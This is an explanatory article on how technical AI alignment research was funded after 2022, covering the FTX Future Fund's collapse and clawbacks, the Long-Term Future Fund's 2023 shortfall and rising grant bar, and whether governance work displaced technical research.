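# Technical alignment research and independent researchers short of funding after 2022

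## Who paid for alignment research in 2022, and what could have cut it

Technical alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Until recently, few governments or universities paid for it. Most of the money outside the AI companies came from a handful of rich donors, many of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. After 2022, politicians and the public took up AI risk, and work on laws and policy grew quickly. Over the same years, several groups of technical researchers reported losing money, colleagues or attention. Alignment theorists, independent researchers on small grants, and university groups were the worst affected.

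In 2022, one of the field's largest donors went bankrupt and the assets behind another lost almost half their value. Either event could have led to the complaints about funding without any change in what donors cared about. In some cases, technical work may have lost funding because governance work gained it.

### The fields

Much technical alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a neural network, or examine the inside of an existing one, and check whether some method makes it behave as they want. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on proofs and conceptual reasoning. A typical problem is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when no human can check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit, ran a contest on this problem in early 2022, called Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

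Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that uses mathematical and conceptual research to study what a goal-directed agent is and how it reasons, for instance about a world that contains the agent itself. In 2022 most of this work still took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that had worked on it since 2013.

AI governance work covers research, advocacy and institution-building aimed at laws, standards, company policy and international agreements. Some of it resembles ordinary social science. *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on grants from late 2021, lists just under $100,000 for two years of surveys of public and expert opinion about AI. Some grants are hard to classify when counting by field, such as the report's $90,000 grant to a doctoral student in computer science who hoped to combine technical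 safety with policy afterwards.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported that it recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before. Most of that money did not go to AI. Through 2022, about 30% of its funding had gone to its "longtermist" areas, which concern humanity's far future and include pandemics as well as AI.

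The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund reported that by early summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It also gave discretionary budgets to more than a hundred outside "regrantors", who found projects that its own staff would have missed. The fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for alignment theory with his students and collaborators. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's team resigned. In a letter excerpted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they regretted that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants.

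Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was the only donor in both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 rounds. A small panel of recommenders scores the applications, and Tallinn decides how far to follow each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed grants totaling about $8.6 million for the first half of the year, and its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists about $9.5 million for the second. Alignment groups received the largest grant in each round, $1.274 million for Redwood Research and $2.179 million for the Alignment Research Center. These totals overstate what went to AI, because the lists also include a charity for voting reform and a group that wants people to have more children.

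The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the main small grantmaker, and it often paid individuals directly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023) counted 327 grants totaling $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023. Not all of that money was for AI.

Companies also spent money on alignment, though nobody outside them knows how much. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first published in 2023, estimates that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied a guess at the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. The guesses are loose (between 5 and 20 people at OpenAI), and the figure is for 2023, so it is a rough indication of 2022 at best. It covers the companies' own employees, so independent researchers could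 get none of this money without taking a job.

Universities contributed little of their own money. McAleese cautiously estimates their contribution at about $1 million a year in normal times, and he thinks most academic alignment groups depended on the same philanthropists as everyone else. MIRI was better placed, because in 2021 it had received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

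### How the small funds depended on the large ones

The median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety, by McAleese's count over all years, is about $257,000, and the median LTFF grant is about $25,000. The larger amount will pay for a small team or most of an organisation's costs for a year, while the smaller will support one person for a few months. LTFF's late-2021 grants include $19,020 for a recent graduate to do ten months of research in an Oxford group, and $17,355 for an independent researcher whose earlier grant had left him short of money. Open Philanthropy also funded individuals through open calls for students and people changing career, but established independent researchers mostly turned to LTFF.

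Small grants are easy to overlook because they cost so little. The FTX Future Fund made 119 grants of under $50,000, which were 45% of its grants by number but less than 2% of its spending, about $2 million. A funder could stop making such grants and leave a hundred people looking for other work, and its annual spending would barely change.

LTFF also depended on other funders. At the end of 2021 it received $2.583 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.417 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together nearly twice what it had paid out in the preceding half-year. Bergal and colleagues expected it to rely mainly on larger funders from then on. They put Open Philanthropy's share of LTFF's 2022 funding at about 45%, while McAleese puts it at about 40%, with half of the funding coming from direct donations. Caleb Parikh, who ran LTFF's parent body, wrote in *EA Funds organisational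 update* (posted as calebp) that Open Philanthropy covered the whole operations budget and that LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy at the same time. If both funders rejected an applicant, the two decisions were therefore not fully independent.

Adding up the funders' totals therefore counts some dollars twice. The $1.417 million appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) and again in LTFF's own grants. McAleese excluded Open Philanthropy's gifts to LTFF from his totals for this reason, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a more recent digest of funders, warns about the same problem.

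The donors were also exposed to the same markets. Moskovitz's wealth was largely in technology companies, and FTX was a cryptocurrency business. Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* that he had promised to give at least the value of 20,000 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, at its lowest price of the year. That came to $19.9 million, and he gave $23 million. calebp thought that falling cryptocurrency and technology stocks explained part of the drop in donations from individuals. A bad year for technology investors could therefore reduce giving by large funders, small funders and small donors at the same time.

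### Money, staff and attention

When people say a field "lost out", they may mean that its grants ended or shrank, that researchers left, or that leaders, funders and newcomers stopped thinking the work was worth doing. These losses don't always happen together. A team may keep its budget while its best people take jobs elsewhere, and a research programme may keep its money and staff for years after most of the field has stopped reading its papers. Money is the easiest to trace because several funders publish their grants. Records of staff numbers are less complete, and the evidence about attention is often only testimony, much of it from people whose own work is at stake.

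Technical research can also receive more money while its share of AI safety funding falls. Suppose donors spend $50 million on AI safety in one year, $40 million of it on technical work, and a few years later spend $200 million, $100 million of it on technical work. Technical funding has grown two and a half times, but its share has dropped from 80% to 50%. The distinction matters here because philanthropic funding for AI safety is far larger in late 2026 than it was in 2023. Some researchers can still be worse off when technical funding grows. Theorists may lose ground in dollars as well as in share if the new technical money all goes to experiments on language models, or the number of researchers may grow faster than the budget.

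### Seven ways to lose funding

There are at least seven explanations for the losses that researchers reported.

1. Funders' priorities moved to governance. This is displacement in the strict sense, and it is simplest where one donor pays for both kinds of work out of one budget. In 2022 the main donors did. Berger named Redwood Research's alignment work and a Washington think tank's AI policy work side by side among the year's AI grants. Tallinn's first round of 2022 paid for Redwood and also for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which received $381,000.

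2. A donor vanished. The FTX Future Fund is the obvious case. Open Philanthropy's loss of almost half its available assets is a milder version of the same thing, and Berger wrote that it made trade-offs between causes "much more direct".

3. Evaluators were too few. A funder can be rich and still lack evaluation capacity, the staff time it takes to judge applications. The FTX Future Fund received over 1,700 applications to its open call and funded 69. Its staff concluded that they could get more than twice the value per hour from other activities. Reading a $25,000 proposal properly may take nearly as long as reading one for $250,000, so a funder short of staff has a reason to drop the small ones first.

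4. Funders or research leaders lost confidence in the work. Theory is more exposed to this than experiment, because so few people can assess it. LTFF agreed to pay $100,000 over two years towards the stipend of Vanessa Kosoy, whose research applies the mathematics of learning to alignment, while MIRI paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, admitted that he had engaged little with the agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions. Support of that sort can go quickly if the referees change their minds.

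5. Applicants multiplied faster than money. LTFF received 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Former FTX grantees cannot account for most of the first jump. If applications had stayed at 35 a month until FTX failed in November, the fund would have needed about 240 in each of the last two months of 2022 to reach that year's average.

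6. Companies hired the people. Habryka used a rule of thumb for LTFF stipends, industry pay minus 30%, partly because he feared that lower pay would send the most talented applicants into industry. A fund that holds to such a rule while company salaries climb will support fewer people with the same money, or lose the ones it most wants.

7. A funder withdrew for reputational reasons, to avoid trouble from a grantee's conduct or opinions. This was on funders' minds after FTX. When Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, LTFF's parent, agreed to separate in 2023, one of the benefits that calebp listed was a lower risk of either one's actions harming the other.

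Some of these causes contribute to others. When a donor fails, its grantees apply elsewhere, so the remaining funds have more applicants for the same money and raise the funding bar, the quality an application must reach to succeed. An applicant whom LTFF rejected in early 2023 might have been affected by the second, third and fifth causes at once, without being able to tell them apart.

### Three questions for each case

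A funding cut decided before interest in governance surged in 2023 cannot be a result of that surge. The date of the decision matters more than the date the money ran out, and the two can be years apart. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. If Open Philanthropy had decided in 2023 not to renew the grant, the group might not have felt the effect until 2026.

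Some funders explain their decisions at length, and Habryka's remarks on Kosoy are unusually frank. Others publish very little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists give an amount and, for nearly every grant, the words "general support", and only three of the six recommenders in its second 2022 round let it print their names. Refusals are documented even less than grants. A stated reason isn't conclusive either, since it is easier for a funder to blame a shortage of staff than to tell a researcher that the work looks hopeless.

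If governance work displaced technical work, the funder that cut technical funding should have raised governance funding at about the same time. A donor's bankruptcy, by contrast, frees no money for other work. When researchers leave, the effect on technical alignment research depends on the job they take next. A theorist who joins a company's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, is a loss to theory and to the nonprofit that trained her, but she is still doing technical alignment research. If she joins a policy institute instead, she has left technical research.

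## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. It had planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to the cryptocurrency news report *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (ChainCatcher, 2022). It passed the lower figure in under four months. About 15% of that early money went to AI, which made the fund a major donor to AI safety, then a small field.

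### How the fund gave money

The fund's regrantors each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars. They proposed grants, which the fund's staff checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects itself. By June, over half had made no grants, while the most active had spent their whole budgets and received more.

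The fund also held an open call for applications, which lasted three weeks, and its staff made some grants on their own initiative. The FTX Future Fund's figures for June 2022 break its giving down by route:

| Route | AI grants | Money for AI | Money for all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 60 | $11 million | $31 million |
| Open call | 15 | $5 million | $27 million |
| Fund's own staff | 1 | $5 million | $73 million |

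Regrantors distributed over half of the Future Fund's AI money, compared with about 3% of its biosecurity money. Many people in AI safety wanted a few months' salary, and often only the regrantors were in a position to know about them.

### What it paid for in alignment

*FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list from July 2022, has 112 entries with amounts and purposes. The largest AI grant on it is $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant based on a language model. The fund hoped the project would show how people could supervise AI systems by checking the steps of their work.

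University researchers also received six grants totaling $3.66 million, more than three times what McAleese thinks universities themselves contribute to AI safety in a normal year. The largest was $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell. At Berkeley, Anca Dragan received $800,000 to develop algorithms that learn what people value, and Sergey Levine received $600,000 to study whether language models trained further by reinforcement learning might deceive and persuade. Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge received $380,000 to train versions of GPT-3 to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helped non-experts judge those arguments. Daniel Brown at Utah received $280,000, and a $100,000 grant was for a doctoral student's research assistants at Columbia.

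Theory had a small share. Besides Levine's grant, the list includes $200,000 to pay a mathematician for one and a half to three years of work with Vanessa Kosoy, whom LTFF also supported.

The fund spent less on individuals but funded far more of them. One person received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research and another $50,000 for six. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of study or research, mostly in AI safety. The fund also gave $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students, and $95,000 to help set up Apart Research, a new organisation meant to bring people into the field.

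Very little of the money on the list was for AI policy. The clearest examples are $35,000 for a policy retreat and $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists to spend over three years on AI policy and skilled immigration.

### Two totals for AI safety

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives two figures for the fund's AI safety grants. The first, about $20 million, matches the fund's own total for June. The second, about $32 million, is McAleese's estimate from the fund's grants database for February to August. He excluded grants made after 1 August because the bankruptcy obliged many later recipients to return their money.

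The difference would mean that the fund awarded $12 million to AI safety in about six weeks, after $20 million in the previous four months. That is possible, since in June the fund expected to make another $25 million of grants soon across all its causes. But the grants in the July list that are plainly about AI total only about $13 million. The list omits more than half of the fund's grants, most of them probably small, and McAleese may have counted some general grants as AI safety.

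Both figures also include awards that the fund never paid, and McAleese warns that this could make his larger figure too high. But FTX money also reached AI safety groups missing from the list. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The $20 million is the better supported figure for the fund's early awards, but it doesn't measure what researchers received and kept.

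### How the bankruptcy reached grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November 2022, in a petition covering 134 companies. In an American bankruptcy, a court oversees how a company's remaining assets are divided among the people it owes. The company's new management, usually known as the estate, can also recover some payments made before the company failed. Grantees could therefore lose money they had already received as well as money they were expecting.

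A few days later, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel set out the rules in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The rules put grantees in three different positions.

1. A grantee whose money had not arrived could join the queue of creditors, provided there was a binding agreement to pay. Such a grantee would be an unsecured creditor, someone with no claim on any particular asset, and in November 2022 nobody knew whether there would be anything left for unsecured creditors.

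2. A grantee who had received money in the 90 days before the filing, from about 11 August, faced what lawyers call a preference claim. The rule exists to stop a failing company from favouring some creditors over others. The counsel expected the estate to ask for all or part of such payments back. A commenter replied that other lawyers had thought these claims very unlikely to apply to the fund's grantees.

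3. A grantee who had received money up to two years before the filing could face a claim of fraudulent conveyance, which alleges that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach. These claims are harder to prove and tend to target large or irregular payments. The recipient doesn't have to have done anything wrong. Two years covered the fund's entire life.

Many grantees did not know at first whether they could spend the money in their accounts. *Clawbacks*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised them not to spend it yet. The estate then invited recipients to return money voluntarily. *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, another forum post, warned them to get a written release from further claims first, because otherwise the estate might ask for the same money again.

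In practice, the estate sought to recover payments from well before August. *Habryka's Quick takes* reports from the court papers that Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay back $22.5 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs and which maintains LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The complaint listed six transfers, three of them from before 11 August. Treating McAleese's cut-off date as the line between safe and unsafe money therefore underestimates how many grantees were at risk.

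Lightcone had already spent the money or committed it in contracts. Habryka wrote that Lightcone ran out of cash in early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. He asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money that Lightcone could return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Lightcone eventually settled, and Jaan Tallinn helped to pay, if the Lightcone statement quoted by the anonymous forum user CinnasVerses is genuine.

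The Center for AI Safety refused the FTX estate's request for information, and in October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported that FTX made payments to the center between May and September 2022.

For most grantees, the risk of a lawsuit from the FTX estate ended in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that recipients should be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not count as a suit. One former grantee replied that his country, New Zealand, has a six-year limit, though he doubted anyone would pursue so small a grant. Another had given the whole sum to global health and poverty charities once the deadline passed,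 so the grant never funded the work it was meant for.

By then FTX's creditors were doing much better than expected. Under its reorganisation plan, general unsecured creditors were estimated to receive more than they were owed. In *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to…*, an anonymous grantee argued that a charity that returned its grant might be able to claim the money back as one of these creditors. Much of the legal reasoning came from a chatbot, and a commenter raised the serious objection that a charity that receives a donation usually hasn't given the company anything of value, as creditors usually have. Still, some grants may have been lost for two years rather than permanently, although a researcher who had taken another job in the meantime would have gained little from getting the money back.

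### Who lost, and who stepped in

Professors were among the worst affected because they had made commitments lasting several years. A professor who has hired a doctoral student on a three-year grant, for example, cannot easily cancel the position in the first year. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) summarized a Reuters report that described researchers at leading universities who never received promised funds, and others who were trying to repay grants before a court made them.

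New organisations had no reserves and often no other large donor. Individuals lost smaller sums, and many had probably spent their grants by November, since a three-month salary approved in spring would have run out by autumn. But they had no employer to support them, and the regrantors who knew their work could no longer make grants.

Open Philanthropy funded some of the affected professors. It gave Cornell $342,645 for Levine's alignment research, according to its *Cornell University AI Safety Research*. That was less than a quarter of what the Future Fund had awarded him, though it isn't clear that the grant was meant as a replacement. Open Philanthropy's lawyers also published explanations of bankruptcy law for grantees in general. Other applicants turned to LTFF, which raised its funding bar.

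Nobody could replace the money the fund was expected to give in later years. At the pace of its first few months, it would have spent around $60 million a year on AI. McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending for 2023 at about $46 million. The projection is crude, because a new fund may start with a backlog of obvious grants, but it suggests that alignment researchers lost a donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy. The fund had also encouraged people to count on later money by telling applicants to start projects no larger than necessary and saying it wanted to fund those that could then grow.

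### Whether governance was to blame

The fund closed because its only source of money had gone, not because anyone had compared alignment research with other work and found it less deserving. The growth of governance work cannot explain this loss, because FTX failed before interest in AI policy surged in 2023.

The fund's other causes lost their money too. By June it had given about $30 million to biosecurity and catastrophe prevention and $34 million to effective altruism, each more than it gave to AI. Governance groups also lost a donor. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance had an $820,000 grant for its work with the United Nations, more than twice what the institute received from Tallinn's first round that year. The Legal Priorities Project, which does legal research on humanity's long-term future, had two grants worth $1.18 million.

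The collapse may have left alignment researchers more vulnerable to a later shift in funding toward governance. With the Future Fund gone, they depended more heavily on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, so a change in either donor's priorities would hurt them more than it would have in the summer of 2022. Evidence that such a shift happened would have to come from those two donors' later decisions.

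### Whether the fund had created its own applicants

Some alignment researchers argued in 2023 that the fund had also done harm by drawing many people into AI safety very quickly with FTX's money and low standards. They said that when the fund closed, these people all turned to grantmakers who could not support them. If so, some of the shortage would have come from the influx of people as well as from the bankruptcy.

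Regrantors made over 30 grants for training or changing career, in addition to their grants to students. Many of the recipients would have needed new money within a year even if FTX had survived. LTFF received about 20 more applications a month in early 2023 than its 2022 average, and recipients of the Future Fund's 119 grants of under $50,000 could account for the whole increase. Growing public interest in AI could also explain it, and the totals don't show where the applicants came from.

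It is less clear that the fund's standards were low. It accepted 4% of applications to its open call, although it turned many down quickly because they had little to do with its goals. The staff thought they would probably have been happy to make the grants that accounted for about 80% of regrantors' spending without giving special weight to the regrantor's judgment. The remaining 20% suggests that regrantors funded some people whom a stricter funder would have refused. The open call also brought in fewer outsiders than the staff had hoped, since most of the promising applicants already worked on the fund's causes or belonged to the effective altruism movement. If the fund increased the number of people looking for grants, it probably did so mainly through its regrantors, who paid newcomers for a few months at a time.

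## The Long-Term Future Fund: the 2023 shortfall and the 2026 closure

LTFF made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each on average. Bergal and colleagues put its acceptance rate at 37.4%, or 50% excluding applications that managers rejected without a full review. Even the lower figure may overstate the share of applications that were funded. At that rate, 327 grants would mean about 870 decisions, but the fund received nearly 1,200 applications, judging by its monthly averages. Some applicants probably withdrew or were still waiting. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), a guide for donors, counts 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023, an acceptance rate of 30%.

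### How the bar rose

One manager takes charge of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may also score it, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold. In November 2022 the managers raised this threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 because less money was available across the field. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers had scored consistently. This first increase came before the 2023 surge of interest in governance.

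The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023 and had $992,870 left on 3 July. Its managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed the funding threshold, and by August they were using a threshold of 2.9.

They could also have paid each person less. After the FTX collapse, Habryka was undecided but wrote that it might be right to cut stipends substantially and lose some talented people, so that the field could survive funding shocks. In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000, about the cost of six average grants, for a year's research by Alexander Turner, whom it had supported several times before.

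### Wentworth's claim that money had become the limit

In July 2023 John Wentworth wrote on LessWrong that alignment grantmaking was now short of money. He was an independent researcher with a $180,000 stipend from LTFF for theoretical work on the concepts that different minds use to describe the world. He said that for several years grantmakers had mostly told him they could fund everyone they found promising and have money left over, but in the past month or two they had begun to have more promising applicants than money. His evidence was mostly casual conversation with grantmakers, including that Lightspeed Grants, a new fund, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for. He didn't know whether the shortage would last, because researchers might have moved into alignment faster than donors, who could still catch up.

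The commenters mostly agreed that small projects were short of money, but disagreed about whether large funders were. One had asked Open Philanthropy's staff, who said they lacked qualified people to hand out the money. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its funding bar after FTX failed, as a funder short of money would.

A third commenter compared the two funders' AI safety grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, averaging about $1.3 million, and LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. The commenter suggested that an established organisation might find it easier to raise $1 million than an individual would to raise $10,000. Someone objected that the deciding factor was whether the grantmakers already knew the applicant. A simpler explanation was that the field had grown without a matching increase in funding. By one commenter's figures, AI safety funding had been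 roughly flat for two years, while the number of organisations grew by about 15% a year and the number of researchers by about 30%.

The accounts support Wentworth on LTFF, which was holding back grants it had judged worth making and had enough cash for about a month. The comments could not settle the question for Open Philanthropy, because a funder turns down good applicants whether it is short of evaluators or short of money.

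The longest argument was about government money. Wentworth expected it to do harm, arguing that politicians can't tell good alignment research from bad, so large sums would fill the field with useless projects and newcomers would have trouble finding the few good ones. One critic answered that France's many permanent, state-funded research posts had helped it win 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the highest prize in mathematics, and that Wentworth's own work was closer to mathematics than to anything else. Another commenter thought the comparison failed because mathematicians can check a proof, but a valid proof about alignment may have nothing to do with real AI systems, and whether it does is much harder to check.

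### The August appeal

Linch (2023) set out what the fund needed for the next six months. Linch is the forum name of Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager who wrote the appeal with Caleb Parikh. Open Philanthropy had stopped giving the fund a fixed grant and had instead offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave. The appeal rested on these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
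| Share of operating costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Expected income** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Gap** | **$4.1 million** |

To fill a gap of $4.1 million, the fund asked donors for about $2 million more than it expected to get. Open Philanthropy was matching donations two to one, up to $3.5 million, and the expected donations would already use $1.4 million of that. The remaining $2.1 million would match another $1.05 million from donors, for a total of $3.15 million, and donors would have to give the last $0.95 million unmatched. Without the cap, $1.4 million of new donations would have been enough.

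By 13 September the fund had about $1.1 million from donors, in the bank or firmly promised, which matching raised to $3.3 million. That would pay for about $550,000 of grants a month for six months, a little over half of what the managers wanted to spend. Linch thought the fund was no longer severely short of money for that period, although it could still have used more. By 21 December donors had given $1.75 million, enough to receive the full $3.5 million match from Open Philanthropy. The total of $5.25 million was less than $1 million short of the fund's target.

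The arrangement was meant to make LTFF less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but once donors filled the match, Open Philanthropy was providing two-thirds of the money covered by the deal, compared with less than half of LTFF's funding in 2022. It was also giving faster, with $3.5 million for six months against roughly $4 million to $5 million for all of 2022. The separation hurt LTFF mainly by making that money uncertain during the summer, because the match, unlike a fixed grant, depended on a public appeal at a time when donations were already falling.

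Linch gave a good reason for the change. Under the old system, Open Philanthropy might have given LTFF a dollar less for each extra dollar from the public, so donors would in effect have been funding Open Philanthropy's other projects. With a match, donors could be more confident that they were supporting LTFF's own choices.

### What the higher bar turned away

To show donors what their money would fund, Parikh ranked the previous six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget could fund. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional examples. The table gives some of these examples, with the score an application would have needed for funding.

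| Budget for six months | Score needed | Technical example | Governance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year of interpretability research by someone with a doctorate in machine learning | $50,000 for a consultant to advise a US think tank's new division on existential risk |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $2,500 for two weeks' work on a paper about antitrust law and AI safety |
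| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations | None |
| $10 million | Lower than LTFF had ever used | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security |

The hypothetical agent foundations proposal would have been funded before November 2022 but not afterwards. That doesn't prove that the managers had turned against theory, because the applicant had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety and had little to show for it, which would count against any applicant. One of the strongest examples on the list, which the fund would have supported even with a budget of only $100,000, was a $55,000 grant for a theoretical computer scientist to look for new ways in which advanced models fail.

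LTFF's actual grants still included small sums for theory after the first increase, when its bar was at 2.5. For February to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues list $30,000 for Tamsin Leake's work on formal alignment and agent foundations, $24,000 for Matt MacDermott to continue research on agent foundations, $8,000 for Alex Altair to develop a general account of optimisation, and the $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy.

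Zhang described the typical applicant who narrowly missed out on funding as a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research and was clearly able and interested but not exceptional. Sometimes a well-known researcher was keen on the project but LTFF's managers were not. Zhang thought the median applicant of this kind would have just passed the threshold of 2.0 and fallen a little short of 2.5. People who had entered the field while FTX was still funding beginners would have faced a higher bar when they applied for their next grant.

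By November 2023 the fund's finances had improved, but it was still turning down work it thought valuable. It published ten lightly fictionalised proposals that it had narrowly rejected. Six were technical, three were about AI policy or company governance, and one was about how Australia could survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. The two largest requests were both technical. One was for $130,000 to fund a year of independent alignment research, partly on the mathematics of AI systems that accept correction, and the other was for $100,000 to finish a doctorate on what can go wrong when an AI learns people's goals from incomplete observations.

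### Why the managers thought they were short of money

In the appeal, Linch blamed the fall in donations mainly on FTX, and partly on weak technology and cryptocurrency markets. The crash had left other organisations looking for money from the same donors. The end of Open Philanthropy's fixed grant added uncertainty.

LTFF was also receiving more applications than before, and its managers thought they were better. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who had recently joined as a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he reviewed, far more than the fund could afford. Habryka attributed part of the pressure to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with established mentors. Many of its participants were applying for money to continue their projects. LTFF had helped to create this demand by giving the programme $316,000 in June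 2022.

Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to judging every good application that LTFF couldn't afford, according to one of the managers who answered questions with Zhang (2023) in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. A grantmaker there estimated that only about 10% of LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. So Open Philanthropy, LTFF's largest donor, had probably never looked at most of the projects that LTFF turned away.

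Nobody at the fund listed governance among the causes. The managers had little reason to hide it, since complaining that policy work was taking the money might have helped them raise more for alignment. But they saw only their own applicants and donors, so they could not know whether a donor who stopped giving to LTFF had started to support a policy group instead.

### How LTFF divided its own money

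The published list of LTFF grants for January 2022 to April 2023 suggests that the fund did not itself displace technical work by making more grants for governance. About 20 of the grants are plainly for AI governance, totaling about $750,000, or 6% of what the fund paid out. More than half of that was a single grant of $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Including doubtful cases, such as an assistant shared between safety and governance researchers, brings the total to about $1 million.

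By the same rough count, technical alignment research and training for it received about $6 million, around eight times as much as grants that were clearly for governance. Most of the remainder went to other causes, including biosecurity, forecasting and community-building, which together received far more than governance did. LTFF gave $250,000 for a large conference and $200,000 to Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events.

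LTFF's governance grantmaking was growing from a low base, with about ten clear grants in all of 2022 and another ten in the first four months of 2023. The later ten were worth only about $234,000, compared with about $1.8 million for technical grants over the same four months. Monthly technical grantmaking was also somewhat above its 2022 level.

The shortage then pushed LTFF towards alignment. In September 2023, one manager wrote that nobody had objected to a recent decision to reserve nearly all of the fund's limited money for alignment grants. The manager was answering a question about AI compared with other risks, so the decision probably reduced funding mainly for biosecurity and similar causes. Another manager said that LTFF had historically made too many biosecurity grants. One manager said they would like to fund well-planned AI governance projects but rarely saw them, so governance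 was not crowding technical work out of the queue.

Governance work did take some of the reviewers' time and attention. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager who had assessed several of the technical grants in the 2023 report, had done alignment research as a contractor for MIRI, but by August he was running the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Another guest manager, Daniel Eth, worked mainly on governance. However, LTFF had also recruited Chan and Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge, mainly to assess technical alignment grants, so its ability to judge technical work probably improved that year.

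### From the shortfall to the closure

People had been talking about replacing LTFF since at least early 2022. It was always short of staff, and in September 2023, according to Habryka, it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time people. Half of its applicants waited about a month for an answer, but some waited much longer, so the average was about two months. The shortage of money had lengthened the waits, because managers held good applications while they looked for donors or another funder. One critic argued that a fund that couldn't meet its own deadlines was a poor candidate to become the main alternative to Open Philanthropy. Zhang accepted much of this criticism, but had become pessimistic that anyone would build a replacement soon.

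By late 2024 LTFF was supporting fewer beginners. Courses and mentorship programmes had taken over some of that work, and the managers preferred people who were changing career after some success elsewhere or who had already trained and could start useful research. More than two-thirds of each MATS cohort still usually applied for money. The managers argued that a fund like theirs needed well over $1 million a year to be worth running, a modest minimum compared with the $1 million a month LTFF had wanted to spend in 2023.

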